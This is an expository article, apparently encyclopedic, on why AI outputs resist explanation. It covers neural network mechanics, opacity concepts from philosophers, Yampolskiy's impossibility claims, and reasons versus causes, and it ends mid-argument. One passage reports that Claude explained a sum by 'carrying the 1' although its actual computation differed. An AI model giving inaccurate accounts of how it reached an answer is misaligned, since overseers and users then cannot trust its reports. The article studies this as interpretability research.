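# The Unexplainability of AI Outputs

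## How an output can be fully computed and still unexplained

People call the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system unexplainable when nobody can say, in terms a person can follow, what in the system led to it. People mostly say this about neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators. Programmers set up a neural network as a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure called training changes those numbers until the outputs are right, so programmers do not write out the network's behavior as instructions.

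Engineers can see everything in such a program and still be unable to explain its outputs. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the numbers that make up Kimi K3.1 Pro, its flagship model, for anyone to download, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Someone with enough hardware can open the files, look up any number and rerun the calculation behind an answer, but they still can't say why the model gave that answer and not another. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it produces certain words and not others. In ordinary software, by contrast, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. The difficulty has persisted through several generations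 of models. The philosopher Claus Beisbart writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even computer scientists have trouble working out why a particular input leads an AI system to a particular output.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, and adds up the results along with a constant called a bias. It then applies a fixed rule to the sum, often replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes the result on. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and each later layer works on the previous layer's output. Engineers call the middle layers "hidden" because they are neither the input nor the output, but anyone running the network can read their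 values.

The network's weights and activations are therefore both open to inspection, and together they make up its internals. The weights (a term that usually covers the biases too) stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations, which are the numbers the units produce as the network processes an input, change with each one.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training procedure runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this with many examples. People choose the layout of the network, the examples, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the weights themselves. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design the rules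 of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge. The journalist Mathew Ingram quotes Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying of the abilities that models acquire, "we didn't go in there and set the knobs."

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, A and B, and one output, y. Its whole content is three lines, in which max(0, …) means that a negative sum becomes zero:

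A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = A − 2B

All four weights leading into A and B are 1. Unit B has a bias of −1, and the output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −2. The network consists of nine numbers, including the other two biases, which are zero.

Feed in x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Then A is 1, B is max(0, 0) = 0, and y is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. Feed in 1 and 1, and A is 2, B is 1, and y is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Other inputs go the same way:

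| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation has no missing steps, and a child could check it. But someone who asks why the output in the second row is 1 can be told, correctly, that 1 minus twice 0 is 1, and still not know what A and B respond to or what the network is doing.

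A person can find a better explanation by comparing the first four rows. The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. A seems to count the inputs that are on, and B seems to detect when both are on. If the inputs are the two switches on a staircase and the output is the lamp, anybody can use the explanation that the lamp is lit because one switch is up and the other is down.

The inputs could instead be doses of two interchangeable drugs, each as a fraction of a full daily dose, and the output a score for how suitable the combination is. In the fifth row, half a dose of each drug gives a score of 1, and B is 0 although both drugs are present, so B cannot be a detector for "both." It measures how far the total goes over one full dose, and the score is highest when the total is exactly that. All nine numbers are the same as before. The inputs now mean something different and take different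 values, and nobody could read either fact off the weights.

Knowing where the −2 came from does not help. Suppose that during training this weight was −1, with the others as above. Inputs of 1 and 1 would give y = 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, here 1. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (y − target) × B, which is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. Training multiplies the slope by a chosen step size, say 0.5, and subtracts the result from the weight: −1 − 0.5 × 2 = −2. This removes the error. (Real training takes far smaller steps and changes all the weights at once.) These steps are a complete history of how the weight became −2, but nobody decided during them that B should count double or had any idea what B was for.

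### How a model produces text

A language model like the one behind a chatbot is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a score for each token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

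The usual formula gives token i, with score sᵢ, the probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is a setting called temperature. Say the text so far is "She fed the" and only three tokens are in the running: "cat" with a score of 2, "dog" with 1 and "fish" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. As T approaches zero the top token takes everything, and engineers use "temperature 0" to mean that the software always takes the highest score. At any other setting it draws at random according to the probabilities.

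This random draw is why a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The draw itself is easy to explain. A computer's random numbers come from a formula, so an engineer who keeps the starting value can repeat the draw exactly. The unexplained part is why the network, which calculates the probabilities without any randomness, gave "fish" 9% and not 1% or 50%.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that shows the difference between computing an output and explaining it. The experimenters gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should make every answer identical, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City."

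The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. The order the server used depended on how many other requests it was handling. Once the engineers made the order constant, all 1,000 texts came out the same.

We therefore know exactly why eight runs differed from the other 992. Presumably the two continuations had almost equal scores, and a tiny rounding error was enough to swap their order. But making the output perfectly repeatable didn't explain why the network scored them so closely, or what in its weights put Queens ahead.

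### The same arithmetic at full size

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 300 billion times as many numbers as the network above. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and *Kimi K3*, the company's technical summary of that earlier model, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. Between layers, each token is represented by a list of 7,168 numbers. Nearly every layer contains 896 sub-networks, called experts. The model uses 16 of them for any one token, so only about 104 billion weights take part in each round. Each round ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, about 160,000 in all.

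At two bytes each, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. A person doing one multiplication per second, and one for each weight used, would need about 3,300 years to compute a single token by hand.

The reader of the small network could try every combination of switches and then name A and B by looking down a short table. That isn't possible with a large model, where a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵² prompts just ten tokens long. The reader also knew what the inputs were, whereas a unit halfway up a large model takes its inputs from other units, which are also unlabeled. In an ordinary network, there are thousands of these inputs, according to OpenAI. Researchers have worked out some pieces. In a small, specially trained model, for example, OpenAI isolated a handful of units that match the closing quotation mark in a line of code to the opening one.

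A model asked for its reasons will give them fluently, but that explanation is another output of the same network and may not describe how the model computed its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how the company's Claude model added 36 and 59, and found one path of computation that approximated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

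### From readable rules to learned weights

Early AI programs did not attract this complaint, at least not in this form. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed bacterial blood infections, used hand-written rules and could list the ones behind any diagnosis. Such programs, called expert systems, were explainable because experts had supplied the reasons in advance. A trained neural network has no such list of rules, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from what networks had learned.

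*Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (Nautilus, 2016) describes a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of complications, so that the hospital could treat them as outpatients. The team tried neural networks alongside methods that produce rules in plain language. The networks were more accurate. But one of the readable rules would have sent home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, whom doctors consider to be at particular risk. These patients had done well in the data because the hospital had always put them in intensive care. Rich Caruana, a machine learning researcher who described the episode with colleagues, reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern. This was a good inference, but nobody could have confirmed it by reading the networks' weights. The article also describes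 an insurance company that Dmitry Malioutov of IBM offered a choice between a more accurate network and a less accurate model with readable rules. The company chose the readable rules.

By then the networks were growing quickly. AlexNet, a photograph classifier from 2012, had more than 60 million weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 40,000 times as many. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus that to understand AlexNet, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers."

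A 1996 experiment that involved no neural network illustrates the current disagreement. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had software design a circuit to tell two audio tones apart, by rearranging components over thousands of rounds and keeping what worked. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but its design made no sense. It used fewer parts than an engineer would have, and several of the parts it needed were not connected to the rest. Thompson took it apart and, after several experiments, found that the unconnected parts were disturbing the electrical fields of their neighbors and that the circuit relied on this interference.

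Thompson's circuit was unexplained when it first worked and was explained some time later. The first dispute is whether the outputs of large neural networks will eventually be explained too. One view is that the reasons exist and researchers lack only the methods, time and money to find them. The other view, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds in a strict form, is that no explanation of a sufficiently advanced system can be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people, however good the tools become.

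The second dispute is about what an unexplained output implies about the machine's agency. No engineer designed Thompson's circuit, and for a while none could explain how it worked. When the same is true of a poem, a picture or a proof, some writers on machine creativity take this as a sign that the machine originated the work and deserves the credit, rather than whoever built or prompted it. Their opponents reply that the missing explanation only reflects what the designers know, and leaves open whether the machine did anything that counts as authorship.

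## Unexplainability compared with secrecy, opacity, unpredictability and incomprehensibility

People can lack an explanation for different reasons, and both disputes about AI outputs depend on distinguishing these reasons. A bank may refuse to reveal how it scores loan applicants, nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, and a chatbot's engineers can't say why it chose one word over another.

The popular phrase "black box" mixes these concepts together. Engineers use it for a device known only by its inputs and outputs. By that definition, a neural network with downloadable weights is the opposite of a black box, since anyone can inspect everything in between. Philosophers still use the phrase for such networks. In October 2026 Beisbart wrote that people consider many AI systems black boxes "or opaque, as it is often put." In aviation, a black box is a recorder that helps investigators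 find out why a plane crashed. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, points out that language models have no equivalent of this recorder.

In AI safety, the phrase can also cover things that companies keep secret. The blog post *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message* (2026) describes a talk in which the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the AI industry conflates what nobody can know about its systems with what companies know but withhold, such as unpublished research and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Her warning is useful, but the post itself confuses "stochastic," which means random, with "fundamentally unknowable." A chatbot's random draw of tokens is easy to explain, unlike the probabilities it draws from.

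### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, where a company or government knows how its system works but won't disclose it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people couldn't read the code even if they had it. The third is the system's scale, together with a mismatch between how it computes and how people reason. The usual training procedure doesn't favor weights that correspond to ideas people already have.

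A court can order a company to disclose its formula, and an expert can read code for someone who can't. Neither remedy addresses the scale of a model or the mismatch between its computation and human reasoning. The debate over unexplainability is about these remaining problems, which even experts with full access to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro face.

### Opaque to whom

Burrell did not define opacity itself, as Schliesser complains in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, another of his 2026 posts. Philosophers most often cite the definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. For a mathematical proof, these are the steps that X needs in order to see that the theorem is justified. The process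 is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X could not know all these elements, "given the nature of X."

Opacity in this sense is always relative to a person. Schliesser describes how, during the French Revolution, teams of human calculators produced enormous mathematical tables. Each calculator knew only her own step, so the whole process was opaque to her, but not to the mathematician in charge, who could in principle check every step. Charles Babbage modeled his calculating engine on this arrangement, which may be why opacity played so little part in early thinking about computers.

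The AI debate borrowed the idea of opacity from the study of simulations. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a March 2026 post by Schliesser, credits Humphreys with noticing, about thirty years ago, that neural networks raised questions already familiar from Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer by making many random draws and tallying the results. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they could not follow all the steps. A network's inscrutability therefore did not by itself make its outputs useless.

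Schliesser's paraphrase of Humphreys adds two practical conditions for opacity: the person who can't follow the steps is the one responsible for the decision, and that person can't follow them in time. Opacity then depends partly on a trade-off between the quality of the output and the effort needed to check the process behind it. When a reader objected that he didn't know how his refrigerator worked either, Schliesser replied that opacity depends on who the responsible agent is. A repair technician can trace the fault in a refrigerator, but Schliesser writes that neither users nor engineers can follow a language model's steps in real time, and that it is not obvious they always could afterwards.

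### Why knowing every step is not enough

The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is a weak point in Humphreys's definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, tests the definition on HadCM3, a British Met Office climate model that in one application gave a global sea-level rise of 0.44 meters from 1990 to 2100. If an element is one simulated year, a scientist can look at all 110 of them, and the simulation is not opaque. If an element is a single addition, nobody can look at them all, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to.

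Beisbart also imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. She knows that some variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but not whether the first fact is the reason for the second. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone differently. Similarly, someone can work through the table for the small network above and still be unable to say what units A and B are for. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Humphreys quotes, made a similar point about a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape," and nobody would know how to find the temperature or the turbulence in it.

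Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. In principle, one could explain the 0.44 meters by the electrical states of the computer, by the calculations it performed, or by what happened in the simulated climate. The first two explanations are far too detailed for anyone to know, but the third is manageable. To know it, a scientist needs to know the starting state of the simulated atmosphere and ocean, the laws that govern them in the model, and that the program solves the equations accurately enough. To understand why the figure arises, the scientist would also have to solve Susan's problem and be able to say how the figure changes if the starting state or the laws change a little.

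A language model also has an electrical level and a level of calculation, but it comes with no level of description like the simulated climate. Climate scientists wrote down the laws of HadCM3 before they ran it, but nobody wrote down laws that lead from a prompt to a poem. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained networks, aims to find such a level. A commenter on Schliesser's June post who works in operations research drew a similar contrast. The commenter wrote that an expert can explain the rules of a traditional optimization model and show how the inputs led to the result, whereas developers first train a language model to predict text and people then ask it to solve their problems.

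### Opaque outputs and opaque training

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard defines two kinds of opacity, according to what someone wants explained about a network. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces an output y from an input x. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from the training data.

Søgaard looks for the causes of opacity by starting with a model that people find easy to follow, such as a small decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. He adds one property of neural networks at a time and considers whether the model becomes opaque. Size makes it opaque, since people can't follow a decision tree with a million questions any more than they can follow a large network. Nonlinearity, meaning that the output does not change in proportion to the input,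 does not make it opaque. Income tax with thresholds is nonlinear, and people can follow it. Intermediate quantities that stand for no single input don't make it opaque either, since people routinely combine volume and density into mass.

Training-opacity has a different cause. Networks learn from small batches of examples in a random order, and the order can affect the final weights. Even a network with only two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order. The two kinds of opacity are independent. A network's random starting weights could match those of a fully trained network, though this is extremely unlikely. The two networks would be equally hard to read, even though one had not been trained.

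Søgaard hypothesizes from these cases that no small model is inference-opaque. The nine-number network above fits this hypothesis, though a reader can explain its outputs only after learning whether the inputs are switches or drug doses. According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, judge how opaque a system is by comparing it with older methods such as rule-based programs. These researchers assume that the older methods are transparent and never define opacity. The argument about large trees undermines this approach, because a rule-based program with enough rules is also opaque.

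### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

Of these definitions, only that of essential opacity requires that an explanation be impossible. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) also makes impossibility part of its definitions. Unexplainability means that certain decisions of an intelligent system cannot be explained in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible." Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

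Read literally, the definitions of unexplainability and incomprehensibility are equivalent. If no explanation of a decision is both fully accurate and comprehensible to people, then every fully accurate explanation of it is incomprehensible to them, and vice versa. But Yampolskiy argues for the two on different grounds. He bases unexplainability on the difficulty of making an explanation simpler than the model without losing anything relevant, and he thinks this problem remains even if the listener is another AI. He bases incomprehensibility on the limits of human memory and intelligence.

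The claims are also narrower than they sound, because they cover only "certain" decisions. Yampolskiy is mainly interested in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) acting in new and unrestricted situations. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is completely explainable and places other systems on a spectrum. The definitions don't imply that a given answer from a present-day chatbot is unexplainable.

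Yampolskiy writes that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That would justify the move, but it would not reveal how the program found it. Schliesser discusses a case in which an answer can be justified without showing how it was found. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that AI systems can reach a mathematical answer as if by helicopter, without the journey from which mathematicians learn. Readers can check every line of a correct proof and still not know how the machine found it.

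In a footnote, Yampolskiy separates both notions from unpredictability, the inability to say in advance what a system will do. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit was predictable before it was explained, because anyone who had watched it work knew how it would respond to each tone. A language model that always picks the highest-scoring token is also predictable once someone has run it on the same prompt under identical conditions. People can also often explain an event that they could not have foreseen.

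### How strong the claim is

People who say that nobody can explain an output may mean any of five things, from weakest to strongest:

1. Unknown so far. Nobody has found the explanation yet, but someone may find it with ordinary effort. Thompson's circuit was in this state until he took it apart.
2. Too costly to find. A method exists, but it takes more time or money than anyone will spend. Humphreys gives the example of a weather model that would need a million years to run, which is useless for forecasting.
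3. Beyond human minds. The explanation exists, but it is too long or too complex for a person to take in.
4. Beyond any efficient observer. No person or machine could find the explanation in a feasible number of steps. In computer science, "efficient" usually means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.
5. Impossible for anyone. No explanation of the requested kind exists, so unlimited time and intelligence would not help.

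Something "unknown so far" or "too costly to find" is unknowable in practice. Writers use "in principle" for all the stronger claims, but they mean a different limit each time.

When an explanation is beyond human minds, the limit is human memory, attention and intelligence. A different kind of mind could understand the explanation and act on it. The human limit may also move, since people with algebra and paper can follow arguments they couldn't follow unaided. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Hajo Greif therefore warns against treating essential opacity as holding in every logically possible world. He argues that opacity is essential only as long as the person has no realistic means of overcoming the constraint.

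An explanation is beyond any efficient observer, human or machine, when working it out takes too many steps. For example, computer scientists have proved that any program that can always work out who will win at chess on an n by n board needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n. A computer with unlimited time could do it by trying every line of play.

Some explanations are logically impossible for anyone. For example, nobody can write the square root of 2 as a ratio of whole numbers, because no such ratio exists. Yampolskiy's concept of unexplainability falls in this category because he extends it to AI listeners, while his concept of incomprehensibility concerns the limits of human minds.

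Humphreys is harder to classify. His definition of essential opacity refers to a person's nature, which suggests a limit on human minds. But his evidence is that simulations are so fast and complex that no group of people can reproduce or understand them "in practice," and he titles one part of his paper "In practice, not in principle." He also accepts that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found a formula for the solution of a model that now needs a simulation, which means that "essential" opacity can end.

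The strength of an unexplainability claim affects what people can do about it. If an explanation is too hard only for humans to understand, a trustworthy AI might check it for us. If no efficient observer can find an explanation, the AI could not find one either, though it might still verify one that someone else supplied.

### The definitions applied to hard cases

The following table applies the definitions to six cases. They differ in who lacks the explanation and in what exactly is missing.

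| Case | Notion that fits best | Why | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trade-secret credit score | Secrecy | The lender knows the formula and the applicant does not | None: somebody already knows |
| A fair die | Unpredictability | Ordinary mechanics accounts for the throw, but nobody measures it finely enough to call it | Too costly to find |
| A weather simulation | Essential epistemic opacity | Nobody can go through all the calculations, though forecasters can explain the result in terms of the simulated weather | Beyond human minds for the calculations only |
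| A million-branch decision tree | Inference-opacity | Anyone can read each branch, but nobody can take in the whole | Beyond human minds for the whole tree only |
| A double pendulum | Unpredictability | The laws are short and well known, but tiny errors grow quickly | Too costly to predict far ahead |
| A poem by a language model | Inference-opacity and training-opacity | Experts can rerun the calculation but cannot say what in the weights led to these words | Unknown so far; anything stronger is in dispute |

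The credit score in the table is a simple formula. If the lender used a large neural network instead, disclosing it would end the secrecy, but the applicant would have only a file of weights, which wouldn't explain the score. The lender might not be able to explain the score either, so it would be misleading to cite only secrecy as the reason for refusing an explanation.

A double pendulum is a pendulum hanging from the end of another. If an error in measuring its starting position grows tenfold every second, a measurement a thousand times better extends accurate prediction by only three seconds. This limits forecasting, but a physicist with a recording of the swing can still explain each turn by gravity and the pull of the rods. In a dispute with Humphreys, the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss pointed out that the double pendulum's equations, unlike those of an ordinary pendulum,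 must be solved numerically, step by step, but that their terms still refer to the world in the same way. Humphreys replied that applying an equation involves more than what its terms mean. Both points can be right, because the physicist can understand the equations and still be unable to survey the thousands of calculations that produce a simulated swing.

If the million-branch tree is balanced and each question has two answers, 20 questions are enough to reach any of about a million endpoints, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Someone who can't understand the whole tree can therefore explain a single output by listing 20 answers, provided that the questions make sense.

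The questions often don't make sense when the tree comes from a neural network. Yampolskiy notes that one can in principle convert any AI into a giant decision tree, which would make it "human-readable not human-understandable." The nine-number network shows how this works. Write s for x₁ + x₂. The network is then equivalent to three branches:

- If s is 0 or less, y = 0.
- If s is between 0 and 1, y = s.
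- If s is more than 1, y = 2 − s.

These branches are easier to follow than the original three lines. But every extra hidden unit can double their number, so 20 units can produce about a million branches, and 300 can produce more branches than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each question is also about whether a weighted sum of the inputs is above a threshold, so a list of 20 answers would be an exact account of why the network gave its output but might mean nothing to the reader.

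The random draw may make the poem unpredictable, and a company may keep the model's weights secret. Engineers can remove both obstacles, but inference-opacity and training-opacity remain. The poem may also be unexplainable in Yampolskiy's sense. If his argument is sound, some decisions of a sufficiently advanced system have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, but the argument provides no way to tell whether a particular poem is one of them.

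## What would count as the reason for an output

Someone who asks why a chatbot gave a particular answer may be asking any of four questions. Take the 95 that Claude gave when Anthropic's researchers had it add 36 and 59:

1. Which computation caused the output? The researchers found part of the answer: one path approximated the sum and another worked out the last digit.
2. What in training made the model compute that way? Sums in the training text presumably did, but finding the two paths does not reveal which sums mattered, or why training produced these paths and not the method taught in school.
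3. What purpose does a step serve in the model? The last-digit path makes the answer end in 5.
4. What justifies the output? Six and nine make 15, so the last digit is 5, and the carried 1 plus 3 and 5 makes 9.

Claude's account of the sum, in which it carried the 1, therefore justifies the answer well but is false about what caused it. People who disagree about such accounts often have different questions in mind. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) rejects models' accounts of themselves because they don't report the mechanism behind an output. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), people who ask "why did you say that?" usually aren't requesting the chain of activations. They want considerations that, if true, would make sense of the answer, and human speakers can't inspect the workings of their brains either. Both points are correct. But a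 woman whose bank uses a model to turn down her loan application needs to know the cause too, because a justification that played no part in the decision won't tell her what to change.

### A settled proof with an unexplained origin

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes, such as polygons and cubes, in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so its limit is 3, which is also its diameter. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that exceeded Hirsch's limit by 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether the diameter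 is always limited by some polynomial, meaning a formula built from fixed powers of the numbers of faces and dimensions. Gil Kalai recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 to try to settle this question. The AI-generated proof shows that no such polynomial exists, because the diameter can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of faces.

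The proof passed Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts writes that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. Huiberts works on optimization, where the conjecture matters for a standard method of solving planning problems. She could not have checked the result by building an example and counting edges, because the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to an AI system she consulted.

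The question about justification has an answer, but the other three do not. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing time the work took or how much people steered it. OpenAI's mathematics papers come from an unreleased internal model, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), so outsiders can't study its internals. Secrecy is only part of the problem. Even if OpenAI published the weights and the full record of the run, mathematicians would still have to work out why the network arrived at this construction when people had failed to find one for years. The Lean certificate doesn't explain this, since Lean would have accepted the same proof from a person or from a random search that happened to find it.

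An output can be justified without a proof. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of them are very accurate. Beisbart considers it fair to say that this record justifies people in believing the next prediction. But the record doesn't show how the system arrives at its predictions.

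Researchers can also identify a cause of an output without knowing what role it plays. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and picked out 12 neurons that strongly affected the result. Setting these neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the lead barely changed, because their values were nearly the same whatever the question was. Yavuz found no evidence that these neurons carry information about any particular city.

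### Reasons and causes

The Lean-checked proof gives everyone a reason to believe that the conjecture is false, but it is less clear that the model had a reason for producing the proof. Most philosophers distinguish two types of reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Normative reasons favor or justify an action, as judged by a well-informed and impartial observer. Motivating reasons are those that a person takes to favor her action and that guide her in it. Many causes are neither type of reason, such as the gravity that makes a stone fall.

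The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1960s that reasons are a kind of cause. Someone can have a good reason to phone her mother but phone her for a different reason, and only the reason that caused the call explains it. If Davidson is right, finding causes inside a model does not show that it lacks reasons. The question is then whether any of those causes are the right kind to count as reasons.

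Skeptics say AI systems don't act for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the view that they at most act in accordance with reasons, as a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without seeing that they are right. The paper adds the social argument that people who give reasons commit themselves to claims and hold one another to them, whereas a model's outputs are only things that people assess. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues from the computation itself, describing a language model as a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. It finds that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit such a rule. This argument is weaker than the social one, because a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention reasoning either, yet people reason.

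On the other side, *Against Coercion* (2026) adopts a lenient test from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent passes if, in at least one alternative situation with a sufficient reason to act differently, it would recognize that reason and act on it. The paper concludes that current language models arguably pass to some degree, since they adjust to what their users want. But a chess program also moves differently when its queen is under attack. Whether it passes depends on whether "recognize" means more than "respond to," which is what the skeptics dispute. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs that act using a language model and store their plans and observations as English sentences. According to one theory, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it with the right causal powers. If the stored sentence "the shop closes at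 five" makes an agent set out at four, that sentence would then be a belief. Many other theories imply the same.

Experiments can at least test whether a given thought, or something that plays the part of one, helped cause an answer. In a second study, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Yavuz recorded the values of 12 neurons while a model answered the simpler question of who the main character is, then copied these values into the run on the two-step question. The model then answered "Simba." Across three small models, copying values this way made the answer start with the intermediate step for 26 of 32 questions, while copying the values of random neurons never did.

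This is some evidence that the models represent the intermediate answer and use it to reach the final one. It isn't conclusive, because values copied from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disruption alone. The experiment also can't show whether the model took "Simba" to count in favor of "Scar," which a motivating reason requires. People who deny that models have reasons in this full sense can still ask about causes, training and purposes.

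### Seo's argument from Kant

The question "why did it judge that there is a dog in the picture?" assumes that the network made that judgment. Seo (2026), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective*, challenges this assumption. Immanuel Kant held that every judgment has a form under each of four headings, with three options under each, which makes 81 combinations. A human sentence usually shows which forms it has. A network that recognizes faces or animals outputs only a number, and Seo argues that the number fits several forms under every heading:

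| Heading | Kant's options | Readings of one output |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | All, some, this one | "All images of this type have a face"; "some do"; "this one does" |
| Quality | Affirmative, negative, infinite (affirming a negative, as in "the apple is non-red") | For an output of 0: "This image does not have a human face"; "this image has a nonhuman face" |
| Relation | Simple, if–then, either–or | "There is a dog"; "if it has these features it is a dog, and it has them"; "it is not a car or a cat, so it is a dog" |
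| Modality | Possible, actual, necessary | "It may be a dog"; "it is a dog"; "it must be a dog" |

Seo concludes that the forms overlap in an AI judgment, and calls this "AI's uncertainty," after the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. The argument depends on three premises: that the output is a judgment, that every judgment has one of Kant's forms under each heading, and that nothing determines which forms this judgment has.

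Seo supports the first premise only in a weak sense. He leaves open whether networks really judge, but says that they function like judges and that people have to read their outputs as judgments anyway. But if an output gets the form of a judgment from the people who read it, that form isn't a hidden fact about the network. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that what an AI output says, like what human speech says, depends on factors outside the system, and that examining the internal architecture won't reveal it. If an engineer trains a network on photographs with the label "contains a face" and then uses it on one photograph at a time, the engineer has arguably settled that an output of 1 means "this image contains a face."

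The second premise is doubtful for much of what chatbots write. Seo himself notes that Kant's table covers statements that can be true or false, so it leaves out orders and exclamations.

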